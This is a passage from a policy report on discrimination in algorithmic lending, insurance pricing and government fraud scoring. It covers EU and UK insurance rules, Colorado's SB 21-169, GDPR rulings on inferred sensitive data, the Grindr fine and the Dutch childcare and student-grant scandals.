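The changes are modest but not trivial. An extra 0.8 points would add about $130 in interest over three years on a loan of $8,668, the average for Black borrowers in 2019. It would also roughly double the 2019 gap in average rates between Black and white borrowers, from 0.8 points to about 1.6. In the magazine example in the previous section, the blind price also narrowed the gap between the groups by undercharging the one with higher costs.

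People who want equal prices for equal risk will prefer the aware model, while those who want smaller racial gaps in borrowing costs will prefer the blind one. US law doesn't leave the choice to the lender. Coots and colleagues say that using the aware model would be disparate treatment, and that the price differences under the blind model could be disparate impact. However, federal regulators stopped recognising disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 2026.

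### Other explanations for the profit gap

The platform aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers, as lenders usually do, and its average targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The lower returns on loans to these groups therefore can't be explained by the platform deliberately accepting less from them because they were safer.

Borrowers may also differ in which offers they accept. If Black borrowers and men were quicker to reject expensive offers, only their cheaper loans would appear in the data. To test this, the researchers used a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 and estimated the returns the platform would have earned if everyone it approved had accepted the loan they first requested. Black borrowers and men still produced the lowest returns. The estimate relies on a formula fitted to people who took loans, and they may differ from those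 who declined.

A lender might instead charge people more because it expects them to be willing to pay more. Coots and colleagues consider this one of the practices a profit test is supposed to catch, because courts have accepted creditworthiness as a justification for unequal loan prices but have rejected "market forces".

However, the audit's profit test can detect discrimination in prices but not in approvals. If a lender refused loans to randomly chosen minority applicants but gave fair terms to the rest, the returns would look the same for all groups. The audit's simulated changes in approval rates also need some caution, because nobody can observe whether the applicants the platform refused would have repaid.

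The audit's use of imputed race is another weakness. Coots and colleagues note that such estimates may make racial disparities look much smaller than they are. Assigning each borrower to the most likely group, instead of using the probabilities, gave similar results, but this check relies on the same names and addresses. The audit also covers only one lender. The auditors expect similar errors elsewhere, but their size and even their direction could vary with the borrowers and the type of loan.

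### Collecting sex without giving it to the model

A ban on collecting data about sex goes further than a ban on using it, which matters to a lender that wants to correct its model. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a non-mortgage lender to compare three legal regimes. The first allows the lender to collect data on applicants' sex and use it in the model. The second allows the lender to collect the data but not use it to make decisions, and the third, which resembles the US rule, prohibits collecting it at all.

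They found that forbidding the use of sex as an input substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. This fits the audit, in which a blind model overstated women's risk. Machine learning models discriminated less than traditional ones and were more profitable. The flexibility that widened gaps in the mortgage study therefore seems to have helped women here.

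A lender that has recorded its customers' sex can reduce discrimination without giving that information to the finished model. It can rebalance the numbers of men and women in the training data, or choose the model's settings by checking how each option affects both groups. Kelley and colleagues found that these methods reduced discrimination but also reduced accuracy and profit by varying amounts. A lender with no such records can estimate applicants' sex instead. In the researchers' tests, this reduced discrimination further and slightly raised profit, but a US lender that fed such estimates into its credit model would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

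### Simulated and real defaults

For the simulation, Gillis had records of applicants' race and could add or remove any input, including for applicants whom the original lenders had refused. But a formula that ignored race generated the defaults, so Gillis could not test whether real minority borrowers default more or less often than predicted from their files. In their audit, Coots and colleagues could measure this from actual repayments, but they had only estimates of race and only data on people who got a loan.

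A model that leaves out race can err in either direction. In the invented college example, the blind model overstated the risk of minority borrowers, and adding race would have lowered their prices. At the online platform, the blind model understated the risk of Black borrowers, and adding race would have raised their prices. Real data are needed to tell which error a model is making, because a list of its inputs would not show it.

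Withholding race or sex did not make the groups' results equal in any of these studies. At the platform, the ban still changed who got a loan and at what price. Its effects depended on how each group's repayment differed from what its members' files predicted, and a lender that is not allowed to record race or sex can only estimate that difference.

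## What has insurance shown about banning a rating factor and about testing the prices?

European insurers may record a customer's sex but may not use it to set an individual's premium. (US lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not even record it.) Colorado and the United Kingdom instead regulate how insurers' prices may differ between customers.

### Why insurers look for a replacement

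To set a premium, an insurer first estimates what the customer's claims will cost over the year, which is called the expected claims cost. The estimate is the average cost for people who share the customer's rating factors, which are facts such as age, address, type of car and past claims. The insurer then adds its expenses and a profit margin.

Competition gives insurers a strong reason to replace a banned factor. Suppose young women cost a car insurer an average of £500 a year and young men £900, and there are equal numbers of each. If the law bans pricing by sex and insurers know nothing else about these drivers, everyone pays £700, ignoring expenses and profit.

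One insurer then notices that half of the young drivers work in healthcare. Women make up 80% of the healthcare workers and 20% of the other young drivers. The job doesn't affect how anyone drives, but healthcare workers cost £580 on average and the others cost £820. The insurer offers healthcare workers a price just above £580, and they switch to that insurer. Its rivals are left with customers who cost £820 on average and pay £700, so they must use the new factor too or lose money.

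Once all insurers price by job, part of the gap between men's and women's average premiums returns, as in the earlier magazine subscription example. The gap was £400 before the ban and is now £144.

### How the exemption for insurers ended

The European Union's Gender Directive of 2004 requires equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services. Article 5(1) bans differences in individual premiums and benefits that result from using sex as a factor in calculating them, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). The ban applied to new contracts from 21 December 2007. Article 5(2) let countries opt out where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

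Every member state used this exemption to let life insurers price by sex. France, Germany and Italy also let car insurers do so, but Belgium and the Netherlands did not.

Two individuals and the consumer group Test-Achats challenged the Belgian exemption for life insurance, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the question to the EU's highest court. On 1 March 2011, that court declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012 (*Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, case C-236/09). Insurers had less than two years to adjust. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Advocate General Juliane Kokott had suggested three.

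The court reasoned that EU legislators had already chosen to treat men and women as comparable, with unisex premiums as the goal. An exemption with no end date would let countries put off that goal forever, which conflicted with the equality provisions of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court did not say that the insurers' statistics were wrong. Because its reasoning depended on what legislators had decided about sex, the Commission did not extend it to age or disability, and insurers may still price by both.

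### What remained lawful

The ban covers only contracts agreed on or after 21 December 2012, so a policy that renewed automatically under its old terms could keep a price based on sex.

Insurers may also still use sex for purposes other than setting individual prices, such as calculating reserves, buying reinsurance and tracking the mix of their customers. A health or life insurer may consider it when interpreting medical facts, because a family history of breast cancer, for example, implies a different risk for a woman than for a man.

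The Commission also allows insurers to aim advertising at one sex to influence who their customers are. They may not refuse anyone because of sex, unless they offer a product for one sex that meets a separate legal test. Insurers can therefore use advertising to get around part of the ban. In the example above, an insurer whose advertising attracted 80% women could charge all its young drivers £580, while one that attracted 80% men would have to charge £820. Each would charge its own male and female customers the same, but women would still pay less on average.

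The Commission allows insurers to use factors correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". A car insurer may price by engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not by the driver's height or weight, which would mainly serve to identify men. EU law also treats a neutral factor as indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the insurer can justify it. Pinsent Masons discussed occupation as a possible case, because a higher price for builders would fall mostly on men.

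The Commission's test sorts factors into permitted and forbidden, but a permitted factor can still have too much weight. As the smoking example earlier in the report showed, a blind model can greatly exaggerate the effect of a real risk factor that also reveals sex. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2016), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, therefore divide the gap that remains after a ban into two parts. One part reflects real risk factors that differ between men and women, and the other arises because factors gain extra weight as proxies for sex. Insurers usually comply by dropping sex from the formula, which allows both parts. An engine-size factor could pass the test and still contribute to the second part.

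### Forecasts and results

The industry predicted that the ban would be expensive. In a 2010 report for the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the consultancy Oxera argued that consumers would ultimately bear the costs. The New Law Journal's *Court rules gender-based insurance premiums are unlawful* (2011) reported ABI-commissioned research suggesting that car insurance for young women could rise by 25%. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* also predicted that unisex prices would probably exceed the average of the previous prices for men and women.

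One way this could happen is that the people whose price goes up stop buying. In the example, the unisex price is £700 if 100 young women and 100 young men all buy cover. If 25 of the women give up driving because of the higher price, the average cost of covering the remaining customers rises to £729, and the premium must rise with it.

Michael Wainwright, a partner at the law firm Eversheds, instead expected insurers to turn to other factors that might be just as controversial, according to Insurance Post's *Insurers could turn to equally divisive pricing factors after gender ban*.

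Under the ban, a man and a woman who buy the same new policy and give identical answers must now get the same price. Men and women may still pay different amounts on average, because their cars, jobs, mileage and claims may differ.

It is much harder to say how far the old gap returned through those factors, or whether the British forecast of 25% was right. The ban applied to every British insurer on the same date, and premiums also change with repair costs, injury claims and competition. A comparison website can report average quotes for men and women before and after 2012, but those averages don't separate the ban's effect from the effects of other changes. Belgium and the Netherlands could provide a comparison for car insurance, since they had already excluded sex from its pricing.

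Germany provides firmer evidence that the ban changed who bought cover. Most Germans have statutory health insurance, but some, including higher earners and the self-employed, can choose a private policy instead. Private insurers had charged women more because women have higher average health costs. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* (Huang and Salm, 2020) studied people who moved between the two systems. After the ban, women became more likely, relative to men, to switch to private insurance. The ban had no measurable effect on the gap between men and women in switching back, probably because the law restricts such moves.

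Economists expect this kind of selection when insurers are not allowed to charge for a known risk. The private insurers' pool of customers became more expensive to insure, and the statutory insurers' pool became cheaper. The study found no significant effect on premiums, but its premium data were imprecise, so it does not rule one out.

In Germany, the ban made private health cover more attractive to the higher-cost sex, while the British forecast was that the lower-cost sex would pay more to drive. Neither measures how much of the original price gap has returned through other factors.

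### Colorado's law on insurers' data and models

Colorado's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), better known as SB 21-169, prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. Under rules set by the state's insurance commissioner, it also bars them from using external consumer data, algorithms or predictive models that discriminate unfairly. An insurer can therefore break the law with a model that uses none of these characteristics as inputs.

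The act did not directly change any premiums. The Consumer Federation of America (2021), which welcomed the act, said it created a process to find out whether unfair discrimination occurs and to stop it. The commissioner writes the rules for that process, and insurers get a chance to correct biases in their models.

The act covers all types of insurance, but the Colorado Division of Insurance is applying it one type at a time. It began with life insurance, where a regulation on governance took effect in November 2023. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the Division extended this regulation to car insurers and health plans from 15 October 2025. Since 1 July 2026 the Division has been able to ask those insurers for evidence that they comply.

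The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have a framework for governing their external data and models and managing the risks. The framework must include written principles for how they design, use and monitor the models. An inspector can check that the framework exists without learning whether Black and white customers with similar risks pay similar prices.

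Answering that question requires a separate regulation on quantitative testing. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, reviewed the rollout after the first governance rules took effect and reported that the testing regulation was not yet final, even for life insurance.

Colorado has shown that a state can hold insurers responsible for proxies without listing every proxy in advance. It has not yet produced good public evidence on whether this changes premiums. Governance rules might lead insurers to find and fix problems, or they might mainly produce documents. Telling which is happening requires results for different groups of customers.

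### Britain's rule on renewal prices

Until 2022, many British insurers offered new customers a low price and then raised it at each annual renewal, a practice called price walking. Insurers used customers' characteristics to predict who was unlikely to switch, and charged those people higher renewal prices.

Since 1 January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, has banned insurers from offering a renewing customer a higher price than they would offer an equivalent new customer for the same policy. The rule covers home and motor insurance and related extras. It does not cap prices, and a customer's premium can still rise if repair costs go up or the customer has an accident.

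The FCA's rule is useful evidence because regulators and researchers have measured its effects, although customer tenure, the number of years someone has been with an insurer, is not a protected attribute. The rule also shows how a rule on prices and a ban on an input can overlap. An insurer can comply by removing tenure from its pricing model. However, the FCA compares the price a loyal customer is charged with the price an equivalent new customer would be charged, so a model without tenure still breaks the rule if it charges the loyal customer more for some other reason.

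In July 2025 the FCA published a study of the rule's effects. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, compared average prices before and after it took effect:

| | New customers | Existing customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2019 to 2021 | £177 | £272 | existing customers paid £95 more |
| Home, 2022 to early 2024 | £222 | £272 | existing customers paid £49 more |
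| Motor, 2019 to 2021 | £458 | £437 | existing customers paid £21 less |
| Motor, 2022 to early 2024 | £569 | £460 | existing customers paid £109 less |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers roughly halved. In motor insurance it grew fivefold. The FCA considers both results a success. Long-standing motor customers cost less to insure on average, so they should pay less than new ones. Before the rule they paid almost as much, and insurers earned much higher margins on them. After 2022, profit margins rose less steeply with customer tenure. If the rule were judged only by whether the price gap narrowed, it would seem to have failed in motor insurance.

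These averages do not prove that the rule caused the changes, since inflation pushed up premiums in the same period. To estimate the rule's effect, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies where insurers had practised price walking with groups where they had not. Prices in both sets of groups had followed similar trends before 2022. Motor prices in the price-walking groups fell by an average of £6.63 per policy relative to the others, with a range of £0.68 to £12.59. They estimate that motorists will save £1.6 billion in total over ten years, compared with an original forecast of £2.5 billion. They found no significant effect on home insurance prices, where the FCA had expected savings of about £1.7 billion.

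FCA supervisors found that most breaches came from technical errors rather than attempts to evade the rule. Margins can also lawfully rise with tenure, because people who care less about price may choose a more expensive policy at the start and then stay for years. Long-standing customers will then include more of these people, even if the insurer never raises anyone's price for being loyal.

### New products for new customers

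Coen, Gavazza and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Inaction*, are less positive about the rule. They analysed 8 million enquiries made between 2019 and 2023 on Compare the Market, the largest UK comparison website for car insurance. For each enquiry they could see every quote, not just the policy the customer bought.

The rule links the prices that new and existing customers pay for the same product. An insurer with many existing customers on one policy can earn more by raising its price, but then new customers will go elsewhere. Coen and colleagues found that policies with many existing customers became less competitive for similar new customers once the rule took effect.

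Insurers could avoid that trade-off by launching another policy. Suppose an insurer raises the price of its Standard policy to £600 for new and existing customers, and launches Essential, with similar cover, for £480. Renewing customers pay no more than a new customer would pay for Standard, but new customers buy Essential, so people who renew without shopping around still pay £120 extra.

After the rule took effect, the third of insurers with the most existing customers increased their number of products from about four to six. Other insurers hardly changed theirs. Coen and colleagues also found that, among people who bought a policy and searched again a year later, the median customer would have paid 40% more by renewing than by taking the cheapest quote. The savings from switching would have been larger for customers whose insurer had introduced a new product since they joined.

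The 40% includes more than the penalty for loyalty, because some people had deliberately chosen a more expensive policy at the start, perhaps for better service. After the researchers subtracted the extra amount each customer had accepted at the start, the median was still over 20%. These figures cover only the period after the rule, because before 2022 a quote on the website could differ from the automatic renewal price. They show that a large penalty remained, but not whether it was smaller than before.

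This is compatible with the FCA's finding that motor prices fell slightly. The FCA measured average prices in markets where insurers had practised price walking, while Coen and colleagues measured what customers lose if they don't look for a better offer. The rule seems to have reduced the extra charge within a product, and insurers recovered some of it by offering different products to different people. Insurers adapted to this price rule much as they can adapt to a banned factor, by finding another way to separate the same customers.

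The pricing rule is still in force, but the FCA is reducing the paperwork that supports it. Its *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) deleted three of the pricing returns from 1 April 2026 but kept the main ones. The FCA has also proposed ending firms' annual statement of compliance. It says in *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) that it has reduced price walking. But if insurers are adapting through new products, monitoring needs to follow customers across products, because a firm's confirmation that each renewal price matches its new-customer equivalent would not reveal the problem.

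### Car insurance and ethnicity in Britain

British car insurers have told the FCA that they do not collect data on ethnicity or use it in pricing. But in *Discriminatory pricing*, the charity Citizens Advice found that people of colour paid about £250 a year more than white people, which it called an "ethnicity penalty". The figure came from 18,000 insurance costs reported by people who sought debt advice in 2021, according to Insurance Times. It allowed for gender, age and income. A 2024 update put the difference at £307, but neither figure accounted for how much these customers claimed.

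BBC Verify, the broadcaster's investigative unit, requested thousands of quotes for the same imaginary driver, with the same car, job and driving history, at different addresses across England. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reports that quotes were a third higher in some of the areas with the largest minority populations, even after the BBC took crime and accident levels into account. Only the address varied, so it caused the difference in price, but the BBC couldn't tell from this test why insurers thought those addresses were riskier, because insurers have much more detailed claims data than it had.

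The FCA could look at that information. In December 2025, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, which analysed 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. The researchers did not know customers' ethnicity, so they used the census to find the share of minority residents in each customer's neighbourhood, typically an area of 1,000 to 3,000 people.

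Average premiums rose with the share of minority residents, but so did expected claims costs. The researchers then compared premiums after accounting for the insurers' expected costs, the customer's age, whether the area was urban and several features of the policy. Most of the difference disappeared:

| Area | Minority residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
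| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

The last column compares each area with a hypothetical area where all residents are white. In Luton the unadjusted difference was almost £300, so the adjustments explained roughly nine-tenths of it. The researchers could not identify the cause of the remaining £28, but suggested operating costs, extra charges where insurers have little data, or risks not included in the expected claims cost. The FCA concluded that differences in risk overwhelmingly explain the price differences, and that lower premiums in these areas would depend on reducing the cost of claims.

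That conclusion relies heavily on the insurers' own estimates of risk. Suppose customers in two areas both cost £400 a year, but an insurer wrongly expects those in the second area to cost £500. If it sets prices by adding 10% to its estimates, customers in the first area pay £440 and those in the second pay £550. A study that adjusts for the insurer's estimate will find no unexplained difference, even though people in the second area are paying £110 too much. If the insurer's model uses a proxy for ethnicity, adjusting for its estimate hides the proxy's effect.

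To check whether insurers systematically exaggerate the risk in minority areas, Barakov and colleagues compared expected claims costs with what insurers later paid. The difference was fairly constant across areas, except in the tenth with the most minority residents, where insurers overestimated claims by somewhat more. Relative to expected cost, the overestimate shrank as the minority share increased. This is some evidence against systematic exaggeration. But the payment figures were missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the researchers could not always tell whether a zero meant that the customer had made no claim. They also could not repeat their main analysis with actual costs.

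The study therefore supports the insurers' explanation for most of the gap between areas, but it cannot rule out proxy discrimination. It also measures neighbourhoods rather than individuals. Everyone on the same street has the same minority share in the data, so the study would miss any price difference between a white resident and a Black resident there that came from their jobs, cars or other characteristics.

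If claims in Luton really are more expensive, a careful driver there still pays a higher premium because of them. Removing ethnicity from the model doesn't change this, and neither would a test that only checks whether premiums match expected costs.

### Should prices follow risk?

Insurers object to bans on accurate factors because they believe premiums should follow risk. When the European court ruled on the use of sex in pricing, Insurance Age's *Insurance industry dismayed by ECJ ruling* quoted Maggie Craig, then acting head of the ABI, as saying that considering sex "enables men and women alike to get a more accurate price". In the example at the start of this section, young women who pay the £700 unisex price subsidise young men by £200 each. The women have done nothing to cause the men's accidents and may reasonably regard the subsidy as unfair.

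The usual reply is that a careful young man should not have to pay for other men's accidents. Oxera doubted that the ban was the right response, but acknowledged in *Risk based pricing* (2013) that some young men drive carefully. Better information about their driving could bring their prices closer to their own risk, whereas a unisex price spreads the cost of other men's accidents across both sexes.

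Another reply, close to the European court's view, accepts that the banned factor improves accuracy and holds that equal treatment matters more.

Price walking is also evidence that insurers' prices don't simply follow risk. It resembles the price optimisation that Maryland banned, and Coen and colleagues note that 20 US states now restrict such pricing. A rule against either practice can bring prices closer to risk.

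The actuarial argument is stronger when it concerns who buys insurance. If a ban on a rating factor leads low-risk customers to leave, or high-risk customers to join because their price falls, average costs rise for those who remain. The German study found such a shift in private health insurance, which is optional for those eligible. This is less likely in British car insurance, because the law requires drivers to have cover and at most 4% go without. A ban there mostly changes how drivers share the cost, although a large enough price increase could still persuade some to give up their cars.

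## What has data protection enforcement shown about limits on sensitive data?

The lending and insurance rules described so far each apply to one industry. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 25 May 2018, covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people. Most of its limits are input rules. Courts have had to decide whether its strictest limits also cover facts that nobody disclosed but someone could infer.

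### What the GDPR restricts

Suppose a bank records a customer's card payments to run her account. Purpose limitation bars the bank from reusing those records for an incompatible purpose, such as selling them to advertisers. Data minimisation allows it to keep only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose.

Article 9 adds a ban on processing special category data, which covers ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions, including explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list.

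Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions, such as refusing a loan, that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses special category data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

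Data minimisation could in principle weaken inference, because a model with fewer revealing features can reconstruct less about a person's group, as the magazine example showed. But an insurer can reply that it needs every feature because each makes its estimate of costs more accurate. Data minimisation has more force where a firm collects data without limit. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* describes how the court tightened the principle for personalised advertising, in a case that the Austrian activist Maximilian Schrems brought against Facebook's owner. A social network may not use all the data it holds on a person for advertising without limits on time or type of data.

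### From stated traits to inferred ones

A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the state ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declaration included the name of the person's spouse or partner. A reader could usually deduce the person's sexual orientation from the two names, even though nobody had to state it.

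The CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) held that publishing such names is processing of special category data. The wording of Article 9 was ambiguous because it bans processing data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might imply a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because the protection would lose its effect if it excluded data that disclose a trait indirectly. It also found that the commission could fight corruption just as well by publishing the word "spouse" without a name. Restricting the input worked well here because the name wasn't needed to fight corruption.

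A year later the court applied the same reasoning to tracking. Facebook used cookies and similar tools to record its users' visits to other websites and apps, and linked the visits to their accounts. In case C-252/21 the CJEU held that this tracking falls under Article 9 if the data allow someone to learn a sensitive fact about the user or anybody else. A visit alone may be enough, even if the user types nothing in. Article 9 applies even if the inference is wrong or the company did not intend to make it. The court left the German judges to check which of Facebook's data revealed such facts.

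Meta also could not rely on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". Visiting a website does not make the visit public, and pressing a "Like" button makes the click public only if the user has knowingly chosen to show it to everyone.

In the third case, a German pharmacist sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, and a competing pharmacist sued because customers had not explicitly consented to the use of their health data. An order consists of a name, an address and a product, and the buyer may be shopping for someone else. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the court, thought such orders were not health data if they allowed only "hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" (Fratini, 2024).

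In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU held that an online order for medicine is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. The pharmacist may still sell online, but needs explicit consent or another exception, such as the one for providing healthcare. The court also held that national law may let competitors sue over GDPR breaches, which gives firms a commercial reason to enforce the regulation.

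### The Grindr fine

Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, and its data protection authority has enforced Article 9 in a case where using a service implied a protected trait. Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay, bisexual and transgender people, shared users' data with advertising companies between July 2018 and April 2020. According to ITPro's *Grindr given €6.5 million GDPR fine for selling special category user data*, the data included GPS locations, IP addresses, advertising IDs, ages and genders.

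Grindr sent advertisers an app ID showing that the person behind a given phone used Grindr, though it sent no field labelled "sexual orientation". The authority considered that this "strongly indicates that they belong to a sexual minority". It first proposed a fine of 100 million kroner, then reduced it to 65 million (about €6.5 million), partly because Grindr had improved its consent process.

On 21 October 2025 the Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld the fine against Grindr, ruling that the app ID disclosed sexual orientation and that users' consent was invalid because they had to give it to use the service (Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr*). Grindr had argued that users agreed to the sharing by pressing "Continue" and "Accept", and could have chosen a different app (heise online's *Norwegian court confirms million-euro fine against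 Grindr*). Grindr did not appeal again, so the fine is final, according to the law firm CMS.

The authority did not have to show that any advertiser had treated a gay man worse, or even that one had looked at the app ID. Under an outcome rule that compared prices or ads between groups, it might have found nothing, even though users had lost control of a fact that could endanger some of them. But the final ruling came five and a half years after the sharing stopped, even though the inference was easy to prove because one item of data pointed strongly to one trait. Inferences by a lender's model may be harder to prove, because the model may combine hundreds of items, none of which would mean much to a judge.

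### If everything reveals something

The judgments are hard to apply. In the mortgage data Gillis studied, ordinary application details predicted whether an applicant was Black better than postcode did. If Article 9 covers any data from which someone could deduce ethnic origin, it arguably covers a mortgage file, and a lender would need explicit consent or another exception before looking at an applicant's debts. The Facebook judgment adds to the difficulty because, if a company collects data in one block and even one item is sensitive, the whole set counts as sensitive.

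If Article 9 covers only data that state a trait or come very close to stating it, a firm can comply and still run a model that infers the trait from many weak clues.

The wide version would be hard to apply literally to search engines. CIPL (2025), a policy think tank with corporate members, uses them to illustrate the limits of protecting data by category, since an engine that indexes the web will inevitably index pages about people's health and politics. In 2019, the CJEU avoided an outright ban by holding that a search engine has to apply Article 9 when a person asks it to remove a link, not before it indexes a page.

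A court could narrow the rule to data that strongly indicate the trait. The pharmacy judgment leaves some room for this, because an order for an allergy medicine reveals a great deal about somebody's health, and the only doubt was whose health it was. The magazine subscription in the earlier example was linked to the group only statistically, and the court has not said whether such a link counts or how strong it would have to be. Any threshold for certainty would also protect members of small minorities less often, because they are harder to identify from the same clue.

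A court could also ask whether the firm actually draws the inference, which would exempt the mortgage lender who only wants to know about debts. But the Facebook judgment makes the firm's aim irrelevant, and the test would work poorly for machine learning because a blind model can price by group without anyone at the firm drawing the inference.

### Solove's alternative

The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks the legal categories of sensitive data cannot be repaired. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that the lists are arbitrary, that their boundaries are too blurred to be useful, and that firms can easily use ordinary data as a proxy for sensitive data. Once the law also protects data from which sensitive facts can be inferred, he argues, nearly all personal data become sensitive, and most organisations are breaking the law on a vast scale. He thinks the underlying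 mistake is to believe that regulators can tell how dangerous data are by looking at the data. He argues that they should make protections proportionate to the harm and risk that come from collecting, using or passing on the data.

A courier uses a list of surnames and addresses to deliver parcels, and a fraud office could use the same list to choose immigrant families for inspection. Under Solove's approach, the fraud office would face much stricter rules than the courier.

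The case for keeping the categories is that they reflect a judgement about risk made in advance. Quinn and Malgieri (2022), in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data*, describe them as types of data that the law considers more dangerous to process than others. A fixed list lets a regulator act before anyone can prove an injury, as Norway's regulator did. It also gives firms less discretion than a rule based on how risky each use is. Under such a rule, the firm usually makes the first assessment, and it may have little incentive to find a problem.

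Solove's criticism is strongest where a system looks safe because none of its inputs are on the list of sensitive data. The list is easiest to defend where disclosure itself is the harm, since there may be no later decision for a regulator to examine. The two approaches can also work together. The GDPR already requires an organisation to assess the impact of processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, whatever type of data it uses. Getting organisations to do this properly is difficult, and two Dutch scandals show what can happen when they don't.

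### Childcare benefits

Dutch parents receive benefits to help pay for childcare. In the 2010s the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud, often over small paperwork errors, and demanded that they repay entire years of benefits. Many fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The office used a model that gave each application a risk score and sent the riskiest ones to staff for checking. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority also found that staff had used nationality to look for organised fraud. It found that in May 2018 the office still held records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, although a second nationality did not affect eligibility for the benefit.

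In December 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million. It relied on more general rules than Article 9, because nationality is not special category data. It found that the office had no need for the data, and that using nationality to select people for checks was discriminatory and therefore improper. It did not have to establish how many more foreign parents the model had selected. By then the office had removed nationality from the model and deleted the records of second nationalities. A separate government scheme compensated the parents.

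An input rule suits this kind of case because the forbidden fact was in the system, where an inspector could find it and the office could remove it. But removing it would not show whether the remaining indicators selected the same families.

### Student grants

The Education Executive Agency (DUO) pays Dutch student grants, which for a long time were higher for students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed the higher rate while living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a simple scoring formula to help decide whom to investigate. Students got a higher score if they were younger, took vocational courses or had registered an address close to their parents' home. Inspectors then visited selected students to check whether they lived where they said.

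DUO did not use migration background, and each criterion seemed to have some logic, especially distance. But students with a migration background may be more likely to take vocational courses and live near their parents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of them fit the high-risk profile, compared with 15% of other students, and that DUO visits 10% of students who fit the profile and 2% of the rest. DUO would then visit 5.2% of students with a migration background and 3.2% of the others, even though it treats any two students with the same profile alike.

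In June 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the students who challenged DUO's decisions had a migration background. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, the figure was 98% in court cases about repaying grants, and the students won one case in four. These figures cover only students who went to court. Students with a migration background would make up a larger share of court cases than of home visits if they were more likely to be wrongly accused or more likely to sue.

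DUO had no data on students' ethnicity. This did not prevent the disparity, but it made the disparity difficult to measure among all students, and the early investigations relied on surnames. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, eventually supplied grouped data on students' origins to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB* presents the resulting analysis as quantitative support for a finding of indirect discrimination.

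Staff choices, which a rule about the formula's inputs would not have covered, also contributed to the discrimination. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when both had low risk scores. The scores cannot easily explain that difference. The consultancy PwC, which investigated for the education minister, found that DUO's staff had contributed through their own choices, for instance by carrying out more checks in areas with many immigrants (DutchNews.nl (2024)).

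The Dutch government accepted that this was indirect discrimination and apologised in March 2024. Indirect discrimination can be lawful in Europe if it is a suitable and necessary way of pursuing a legitimate aim, such as catching fraud. DUO could not show that its criteria were suitable. It had given some students higher scores without proper justification and had never evaluated whether the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). Its own inspections could not easily have shown whether it worked, because an agency that mainly visits students who fit a profile will mainly find fraud among them.

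The two cases differ in almost every respect except who suffered:

| | Childcare benefits | Student grants |
|---|---|---|
| Contested inputs | Nationality | Age, type of education, distance from parents |
| Legal problem | No need for the data, and discriminatory use of it | Indirect discrimination without adequate justification |
| How investigators found it | By examining what the office held and used | By comparing how often DUO checked different groups |
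| Change to the system | Removal of nationality | Random selection |
| Money | €2.75 million fine, plus a compensation scheme for parents | About €61 million set aside to compensate students |

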